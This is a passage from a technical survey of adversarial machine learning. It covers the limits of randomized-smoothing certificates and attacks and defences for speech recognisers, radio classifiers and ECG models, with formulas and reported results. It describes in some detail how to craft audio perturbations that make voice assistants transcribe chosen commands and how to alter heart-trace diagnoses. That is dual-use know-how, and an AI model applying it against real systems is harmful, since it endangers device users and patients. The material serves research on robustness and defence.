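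Sun and colleagues' fine-tuned system certified 8.83% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.75, which is enough to cover the usual budget of 8/255. The best adversarially trained network has a measured robust accuracy of 73.71% at that budget. The true gap may be smaller, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and measured accuracy is an upper bound, but a defender who insists on proof still gives up most of the accuracy.

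The same radius covers a smaller change per value in larger images. A 224 × 224 photograph has 150,528 values, so a radius of 0.5 covers a change of only a third of a brightness step in each. Even a radius of 3.0 covers about two steps, half the 4/255 budget common on ImageNet.

Other kinds of noise are unlikely to help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that for a wide class of noise distributions, the largest $\ell_\infty$ radius that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of input values.

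Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger image can tolerate more noise. Enlarging a picture from 56 to 224 pixels across could allow $\sigma$ to be four times as large, because averaging each block of 4 × 4 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter. But the divisor in the conversion to $\ell_\infty$ also grows by a factor of four, so the $\ell_\infty$ guarantee doesn't change.

### What the guarantee means for a single image

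The theorem guarantees that $g$ gives one label throughout the radius, but that label can be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input. It gets a certificate at every input even though its output doesn't depend on the image.

They also stress that an attacked image can itself be certified. In the linear example, the attacked cat has a score of −0.23 and is 0.36 from the decision boundary, so smoothing certifies it as a dog with a radius of 0.36. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate can't show whether anyone has tampered with an input, and they worry that the word "guarantee" will persuade users that it can. An attacker who can see the radius also learns how far from the input to search.

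Their objection applies to an unlabeled image. It doesn't apply to certified accuracy, which researchers measure on clean test images with known labels. A defender who knows the attacker's $\ell_2$ budget can also learn something from an incoming image's certificate. If the certified radius is larger than the budget, the original image lies within that radius, so $g$ would have given the original the same label. The attacked cat fails this test, because its radius is 0.36 and the attack had a length of 0.99.

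The certificate applies to the label, so it doesn't guarantee recovery of the original picture either. *DiffSmooth* (2023) proves that a diffusion model's output is, with high probability, within a bounded distance of the original. But when Hedayatnia and colleagues added noise to 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and denoised them in one step, the results differed more from the originals as $\sigma$ grew, as measured by both Euclidean distance and perceived similarity.

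Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, because the random copies may have been unusually favourable. On average, at most ten in 10,000 certificates would be false.

The guarantee applies to an ideal vote over infinitely many copies. A working system uses fewer and abstains when the result is close. On clean ImageNet images, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make the system abstain more often without causing a wrong answer. In the example with a radius of 0.64, a perturbation of length 0.5 can cut the majority to 61%, and a system with 100 copies would then usually abstain.

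### Why better attacks do not lower the figures

Athalye and colleagues could break defences in 2018 because the claims of robustness rested on the failure of particular attacks. A certificate instead covers every perturbation within the radius, including those that no known attack would find. The proof uses only the count of votes, which misleading gradients can't inflate because the procedure never computes a gradient. Later researchers can prove a larger radius or train a better denoiser, but a stronger version of PGD can't reduce a correctly computed certified accuracy.

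*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) showed that a computer's rounding of decimal numbers can lead to false certificates, including some from randomised smoothing. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) could not reproduce the attack on smoothing, and suggests that the reported changes of label may have been chance variation in the vote. It nevertheless proposes a version of smoothing that rounding can't invalidate. The certificates also don't cover attacks outside the stated norm, such as rotating the picture.

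### The cost in accuracy and computation

The noise lowers accuracy even when nobody attacks. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet classifier is right on 88.6% of clean images without smoothing. With smoothing, this falls to 82.8% at $\sigma = 0.25$, 77.1% at 0.5 and 60.0% at 1.0.

Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify all 50,000 validation images at over 1,500 GPU-hours. Carlini and colleagues' system processes 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second on an A100 graphics card, so 100,000 noisy copies of one picture take about two minutes, and the whole test set would take two weeks on one card. Predicting a label without a radius is much faster, taking Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

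Researchers have recently tried to reduce the number of noisy copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network near each input, an approximation that Cohen and colleagues' theorem does not need. The paper reports certification nearly ten times as fast, with higher certified accuracy.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) considers attackers who insert extra elements into an input. It replaces the 1,950 copies used for each certificate with a single pass through a network, though it still uses 50 copies to choose the label. But this method limits the rate of false certificates only on average across inputs. The paper also tests its certificates against an attack designed to break randomised smoothing, a step that the original proof made unnecessary.

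## Speech, radio and medical signals

Speech recordings, radio transmissions and heart traces are lists of numbers, like images, so an attacker can use the same gradient-based methods to fool networks that process them. But these numbers form a signal over time, which changes how researchers measure a perturbation and sometimes the kind of output the network produces. The perturbation may also have to pass through a loudspeaker, an antenna or an electrode before it reaches the network.

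### Measuring a perturbation in decibels

The speech systems described here receive 16,000 samples per second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. A change of 100 could be obvious in a whisper and inaudible in a shout, so researchers compare the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the recording:

$$\text{dB}_x(\delta) = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\max_i |\delta_i|}{\max_i |x_i|}$$

A perturbation whose peak is 1% of the recording's peak measures −40 dB, and one at 10% measures −20 dB. The usual image budget of 8/255 would be about −30 dB for a picture whose brightest value is 1.

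Like the image norms, this measure only approximates what a person would notice. One loud word raises the recording's peak, which makes the perturbation count as quieter even if a listener can hear it in the pauses. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, instead used auditory masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one close to it in pitch and time. They confirmed with human listeners that the perturbations were effectively imperceptible, and every attack still produced the chosen sentence.

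### Making a speech recogniser write a chosen sentence

A speech recogniser has to produce a whole sentence instead of choosing one label from a short list. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of the DeepSpeech recogniser. DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 frames per second and gives a probability to every letter, the space and a special "blank" symbol in each frame. To turn a sequence of these symbols into text, it merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. For example, if a dash stands for the blank, "aab--b" becomes "abb".

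Many symbol sequences, called alignments, produce the same text. The probability of a phrase $t$ is the sum over all of them:

$$P(t \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to t} \prod_i P_i(\pi_i \mid x)$$

where $P_i(\pi_i \mid x)$ is the probability of the alignment's symbol at frame $i$. Suppose a recording has two frames, and each gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.3. The alignments "aa", "a-" and "-a" all produce "a", so its probability is 0.36 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.72. The connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, about 0.33 here. It is differentiable, so an attacker can lower it for any chosen sentence.

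Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings of spoken sentences and chose ten wrong transcripts at random for each. They then solved

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, L_{\text{CTC}}(x + \delta, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

Each time they found a perturbation that worked, they lowered the limit $\tau$ and continued, for up to 5,000 steps. They got the exact target sentence in every case, with a mean perturbation of −31 dB, roughly the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. About the mean, 95% of perturbations were between −15 dB and −45 dB. At −15 dB, the perturbation's peak is 18% of the recording's.

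The same method can make the recogniser transcribe classical music as speech, with a mean perturbation of −20 dB. Hiding speech is easier, since perturbations below −45 dB were enough to make DeepSpeech transcribe any phrase as silence.

FGSM did not work for targeted attacks on speech. Moving in its direction lowered the loss quickly at first, but the loss levelled off before the target sentence appeared. This fits the evidence from images that networks are close to linear near an input but not further away. A single step could still cause misspellings, but these are little use to an attacker who wants a phone to obey a particular command.

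### Surviving the microphone

Adding a small amount of random noise to Carlini and Wagner's adversarial recordings removes the target transcript, and so does playing them through a loudspeaker to a microphone. An attacker who expects such changes can plan for them. By averaging over random noise with EOT, Carlini and Wagner made perturbations that survived noise at −30 dB but were about 10 dB louder. They used BPDA to make perturbations that survived MP3 compression, and these were about 15 dB louder, or more than five times the amplitude.

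Qin and colleagues used simulated room distortions in the same way. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) repeated that attack on 100 recordings in *WaveGuard*, and it succeeded on 47. They also describe Devil's Whisper, an attack that hid commands in music played to commercial voice assistants such as Google Home and Amazon Alexa. It succeeded with 98% of its target commands, although success depended on the volume, the distance and the brand of loudspeaker.

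### Radio signals

A radio transmitter encodes data by varying a wave, for example in its amplitude or phase. The method is called modulation, and a receiver may use a neural network to identify which modulation a signal uses. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, attacked a network that classifies short signals of 256 numbers each into eleven modulations.

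They measured the perturbation by its power, which is proportional to its squared $\ell_2$ norm, and compared it with the power of the signal and of the background noise:

$$\text{PNR} = \text{PSR} + \text{SNR} \quad \text{(in decibels)}$$

Sadeghi and Larsson call a perturbation imperceptible if it is no stronger than the noise, meaning a perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) of at most 0 dB, because noise already disturbs the received signal that much. Such a perturbation can still be large compared with the signal. At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 10 dB, a perturbation as strong as the noise has a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −10 dB, which is a tenth of the signal's power and about a third of its amplitude.

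Their white-box attack computes the gradient towards each class, uses a bisection search to find the shortest step in each direction that changes the label, and applies the shortest of these steps. At all three signal-to-noise ratios they tested, perturbations about as strong as the noise caused the network to misclassify every signal.

That attacker has to know the signal in advance and transmit exactly in time with it. To avoid this, Sadeghi and Larsson looked for a single perturbation that works on most signals. They computed the gradients for a sample of signals, scaled them to equal length and took their first principal component, the direction that best summarises them. This universal perturbation halved the network's accuracy with a tenth of the signal's power. It was nearly as effective when they designed it on a different network and shifted it by a random amount in time.

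Random jamming of the same power did much less damage, as expected from the linear cat-and-dog example. Random noise with 256 components has only about one-sixteenth of its length along any one direction. A jammer would therefore need about 16 times the amplitude, or 256 times the power, to shift a linear classifier's score as far as an aligned perturbation does.

The experiments added the perturbation directly to the received signal. On a real link, the attacker's transmission would also change in strength and phase in transit. The tolerance to time shifts removes one obstacle for the attacker, but the experiments did not test these other distortions.

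### Electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and some smartwatches can take one. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), Han, Hu and colleagues attacked a network that classifies ECGs as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms or noise. They published a later version in *Nature Medicine* as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020).

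Ordinary PGD adds small square steps to the trace that no heart would produce. Han and colleagues therefore optimised a list of numbers $\theta$ and smoothed it before adding it to the trace:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta * K_i$$

Each $K_i$ is a bell-shaped set of weights, and the operation $*$ replaces every value with a weighted average of its neighbours. The attack used five such filters, each 5 to 19 samples wide, and ran PGD on $\theta$ instead of on the trace.

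The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test ECGs that the network had classified correctly. Two clinicians compared 250 attacked traces with their originals and, on average, judged that both traces belonged to the same class in 98.6% of the pairs. They correctly picked out the attacked trace 95% of the time for ordinary PGD but only 62% of the time for the smoothed attack. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

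These perturbations withstood noise much better than the speech ones. Han and colleagues added random noise to each perturbation, smoothed it again and clipped it to the budget. This still produced adversarial examples for 87.6% of the ECGs they had successfully attacked. One likely reason is that Han and colleagues raised the loss as far as the budget allowed, whereas Carlini and Wagner shrank their perturbations until they barely worked.

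Changing a signal file is easier than changing what the sensor records. In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021), Ono, Sugawara and colleagues built a signal generator that injects perturbations into an ECG sensor's readings. The generator changed the diagnosis in three to five of 40 attempts over two minutes.

Han and colleagues did not test a repair. As defenses, they suggested mathematical proofs of robustness, features with a known medical meaning, such as the interval between heartbeats, and secure devices that can certify a recording is unaltered. Such devices would stop someone from editing a stored file, but not from interfering with the electrodes.

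### Comparing a transcript with its own beginning

Speech has a structure over time that a defender can check without a label. If a recogniser hears only the first half of a sentence, it should write roughly what it writes for that half when it hears everything. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, turned this into a test:

1. Transcribe the whole recording.
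2. Cut out the first portion $k$, for example the first half, and transcribe it alone.
3. Take the same length of text from the start of the full transcript.
4. Count the differences between the two texts, and flag the recording if there are too many.

In one example, a speech recogniser transcribed an unaltered recording as "then good bye said the rats and they went home". Given only the first half, it produced "then good bye said the raps", which nearly matches the start of the full transcript. It transcribed an attacked recording as "this is an adversarial example", but the first half of that recording as "thes on adequate". The perturbation worked only on the whole recording, because a recurrent network's output at each moment also depends on the rest of the recording.

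The test had an AUC of about 0.93 on two speech datasets when it used half of each recording. It is a similar kind of detector to the patch check for street scenes. It doesn't recover the correct transcript of a flagged recording, so the defender can only reject the recording or ask the speaker to repeat the command. The test also doesn't suit one-word commands, which have little structure to compare.

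Yang and colleagues tried several attacks that took the test into account. Changing only the first portion of the recording worked in 2% of cases. Attacking the two parts separately and joining them failed because the recogniser transcribed the joined recording differently. A third attack lowered the loss for the full sentence and its first portion together. When the attacker knew which portion the defender would use, this attack cut the test's AUC to about 0.6, close to random guessing. When the portion was chosen at random between 20% and 80%, the AUC was still 0.89, and they concluded that the random version was robust.

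Tramèr and colleagues included this test among the thirteen defences they retested in 2020. It was the only non-image defence they had seen at the three leading machine-learning conferences. They noticed that the third attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the perturbation, a sign that the attack was faulty.

They implemented the same idea again:

$$\min_\delta \; L_{\text{CTC}}(x + \delta,\, t) + L_{\text{CTC}}\big((x + \delta)_{1..k},\, t_{1..l}\big)$$

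Here $(x+\delta)_{1..k}$ is the first portion of the recording, and $t_{1..l}$ is the start of the target sentence, cut to the length of the recogniser's current transcript of that portion. Using the start of the current full transcript instead would make the two terms conflict, because that transcript does not yet match the target while the attack is running. They found that running the attack for the first quarter, half and three quarters at once also covered the portions in between.

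The attack produced the target sentence and fooled the randomised detector every time. The median perturbation rose from 41 to 46 on the 16-bit scale, an increase of 1 dB. Choosing the portion at random therefore added almost no protection, as with the random image resizing that EOT defeated.

### Transforming and rebuilding the sound

Yang and colleagues also tested simple repairs. In one experiment, an attack on one-word commands changed each sample by at most 5 and succeeded 84% of the time. Rounding every sample to the nearest multiple of 256 cut the attack's success rate to 2.1%, but the recognizer classified only 63.8% of the attacked recordings correctly and classified many of the rest as another wrong word.

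Attacks that took each repair into account succeeded against the full sentence recogniser between 90% and 100% of the time. The perturbations were louder, at about −21 dB for reducing the sampling rate and about −10 dB for rounding. At −10 dB, a perturbation's peak amplitude is nearly a third of the recording's, so the attack on rounding was easy to hear.

WaveGuard uses transformations like these to detect adversarial audio. It transcribes a recording before and after transforming it, and flags the recording if the two transcripts differ too much. Hussain and colleagues compared three basic transformations with two that break the sound down and reconstruct it.

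The first of the two uses a Mel spectrogram, a table of how much sound there is in each pitch band at each moment. WaveGuard computes this table with 80 bands, spaced roughly as people perceive pitch, and discards the phase of the waves. It then estimates a waveform that would produce the same table. An attacker who wants both transcripts to match a chosen sentence needs a perturbation that works in the original waveform and is also preserved in the table.

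The second, linear predictive coding, uses a simple model of the human voice. It predicts each sample from the $p$ samples before it:

$$x(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k\, x(n-k) + e(n)$$

The coefficients $a_k$ describe the shape of the vocal tract, and $e(n)$ is the remaining sound that drives it. WaveGuard fits the coefficients to short overlapping windows with $p = 20$ and replaces $e(n)$ with random noise. The resulting audio sounds different but keeps most of what identifies the words.

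When attackers were unaware of the defence, both methods detected every targeted attack in the tests. They sometimes restored the original text too. In one example, the transcript of an attacked recording changed from "hey google" back to the speaker's words, "this is no place for you". The attack that accounts for room distortions was harder to reverse, and the rebuilt recording was transcribed as nonsense that matched neither the original sentence nor the attacker's.

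Hussain and colleagues then attacked the whole system. The attack lowered the CTC loss of the target sentence for both the original and the transformed recording. It used BPDA to get gradients through the transformations. These are the results on DeepSpeech, with amplitudes on the 16-bit scale:

| Transformation | Largest change allowed | Average peak used | Relative loudness | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
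| None | 500 | 81 | −45.3 dB | – |
| Lower sampling rate | 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 0.31 |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 0.11 |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 0.45 |
| Mel spectrogram | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.97 |
| Linear prediction | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.94 |
| Mel spectrogram | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 0.48 |
| Linear prediction | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 0.21 |

The three basic transformations failed against quiet perturbations. The attack on rounding was more than 25 dB quieter than Yang and colleagues' version, even though it had to overcome coarser, 6-bit rounding, so the earlier attack was far from the best available. The two rebuilding methods failed only when the perturbation was loud enough to hear clearly.

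This is better evidence than most purifiers for images have, because the attack ran through the defence. But the attack may not have been strong enough. With the Mel spectrogram and a limit of 500, it produced the target sentence from the *untransformed* recording only 34% of the time. Without the defence, it had done so every time with a perturbation averaging 81. The success rate may have fallen because the two goals conflict, but the approximate gradients may also have been poor, and the attack weighted both goals equally throughout.

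Loudness also only partly limits an attacker. The attack did not use auditory masking, which might have hidden some of the extra sound, and a clearly audible perturbation can work if nobody is near the device. Rebuilding the sound took less than 0.8 seconds per recording on a processor that needed 2.5 seconds to transcribe it.

### Reconstructing a voice

Speaker verification checks whether a recording comes from the claimed speaker, for example before granting access to an account. Because the system can only accept or reject a recording, any change that moves it off the wrong answer gives the correct one.

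Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial defense for automatic speaker verification by cascaded self-supervised learning models*, purify a recording by passing it through several networks in turn and giving the final reconstruction to the verification system. Each network is trained on unlabelled speech to reconstruct the clean version from a damaged one. The paper reports that this defence worked whether or not the attacker knew about the networks.

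Wu and Li (2021), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness for Speaker Verification by Self-Supervised Learning*, add a detector and explain that the repair treats the perturbation as a kind of noise. This is a weak basis for a repair, as it is with images. An attacker who has the networks' weights can also attack the whole chain, so the strength of the claim about informed attackers depends on how strong an attack the designers tested.

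*Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification* (2023) replaces the reconstruction networks with a diffusion model. It reports that this protected against attacks in both norms better than three other purifiers, while preserving performance on genuine recordings. One of the three was TERA, a self-supervised speech model that gave some protection without being trained for purification. The attacks were PGD and BIM, which differ mainly in where they start. Neither is a good test of a purifier unless its gradient is computed through the purification steps.

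### Diffusion purification of speech

*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes AudioPure, which adapts DiffPure to spoken commands. AudioPure adds a little noise to the waveform, removes it step by step with a diffusion model trained on audio, converts the result to a Mel spectrogram and classifies the spectrogram.

Because a spectrogram is a two-dimensional table, the designers also tried purifying it with an image model, but found this less effective. An image model also needs a fixed-size input, whereas recordings vary in length. Using DiffPure's procedure unchanged on waveforms left audible noise in the output and lowered accuracy, so the designers added less fresh noise during denoising.

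"Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model" reports that AudioPure's robust accuracy was up to 20 points higher than that of adversarial training. The attacker in its tests knew about the purifier and computed gradients through it with the adjoint method. The paper also tested EOT and black-box attacks. But DiffPure was evaluated with the same gradient method, and attacks with better gradients later cut its reported accuracy by about 24 points. AudioPure's accuracy may not fall as far, since the data and the diffusion model are different, but a drop of that size could erase the 20-point gain.

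AudioPure can also serve as the denoiser in randomised smoothing, and Wu and colleagues report certified accuracy more than five points above their baselines. However, the guarantee covers only quiet perturbations. A one-second command has 16,000 samples, so an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 covers a change of 0.004 in every sample. For a recording that peaks at 1, this is −48 dB, far quieter than the −31 dB average of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

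Tramèr and colleagues' attack on the temporal-dependency test is the closest counterpart in speech to the strict retests of image defences, but it targeted a detector, not a purifier. No one seems to have published an independent test of AudioPure or the speaker-verification purifiers with exact gradients, and purification for radio and ECG classifiers has even less evidence. Saving every purification step for such a test of AudioPure would not take too much memory, because a one-second command has only about five times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image.
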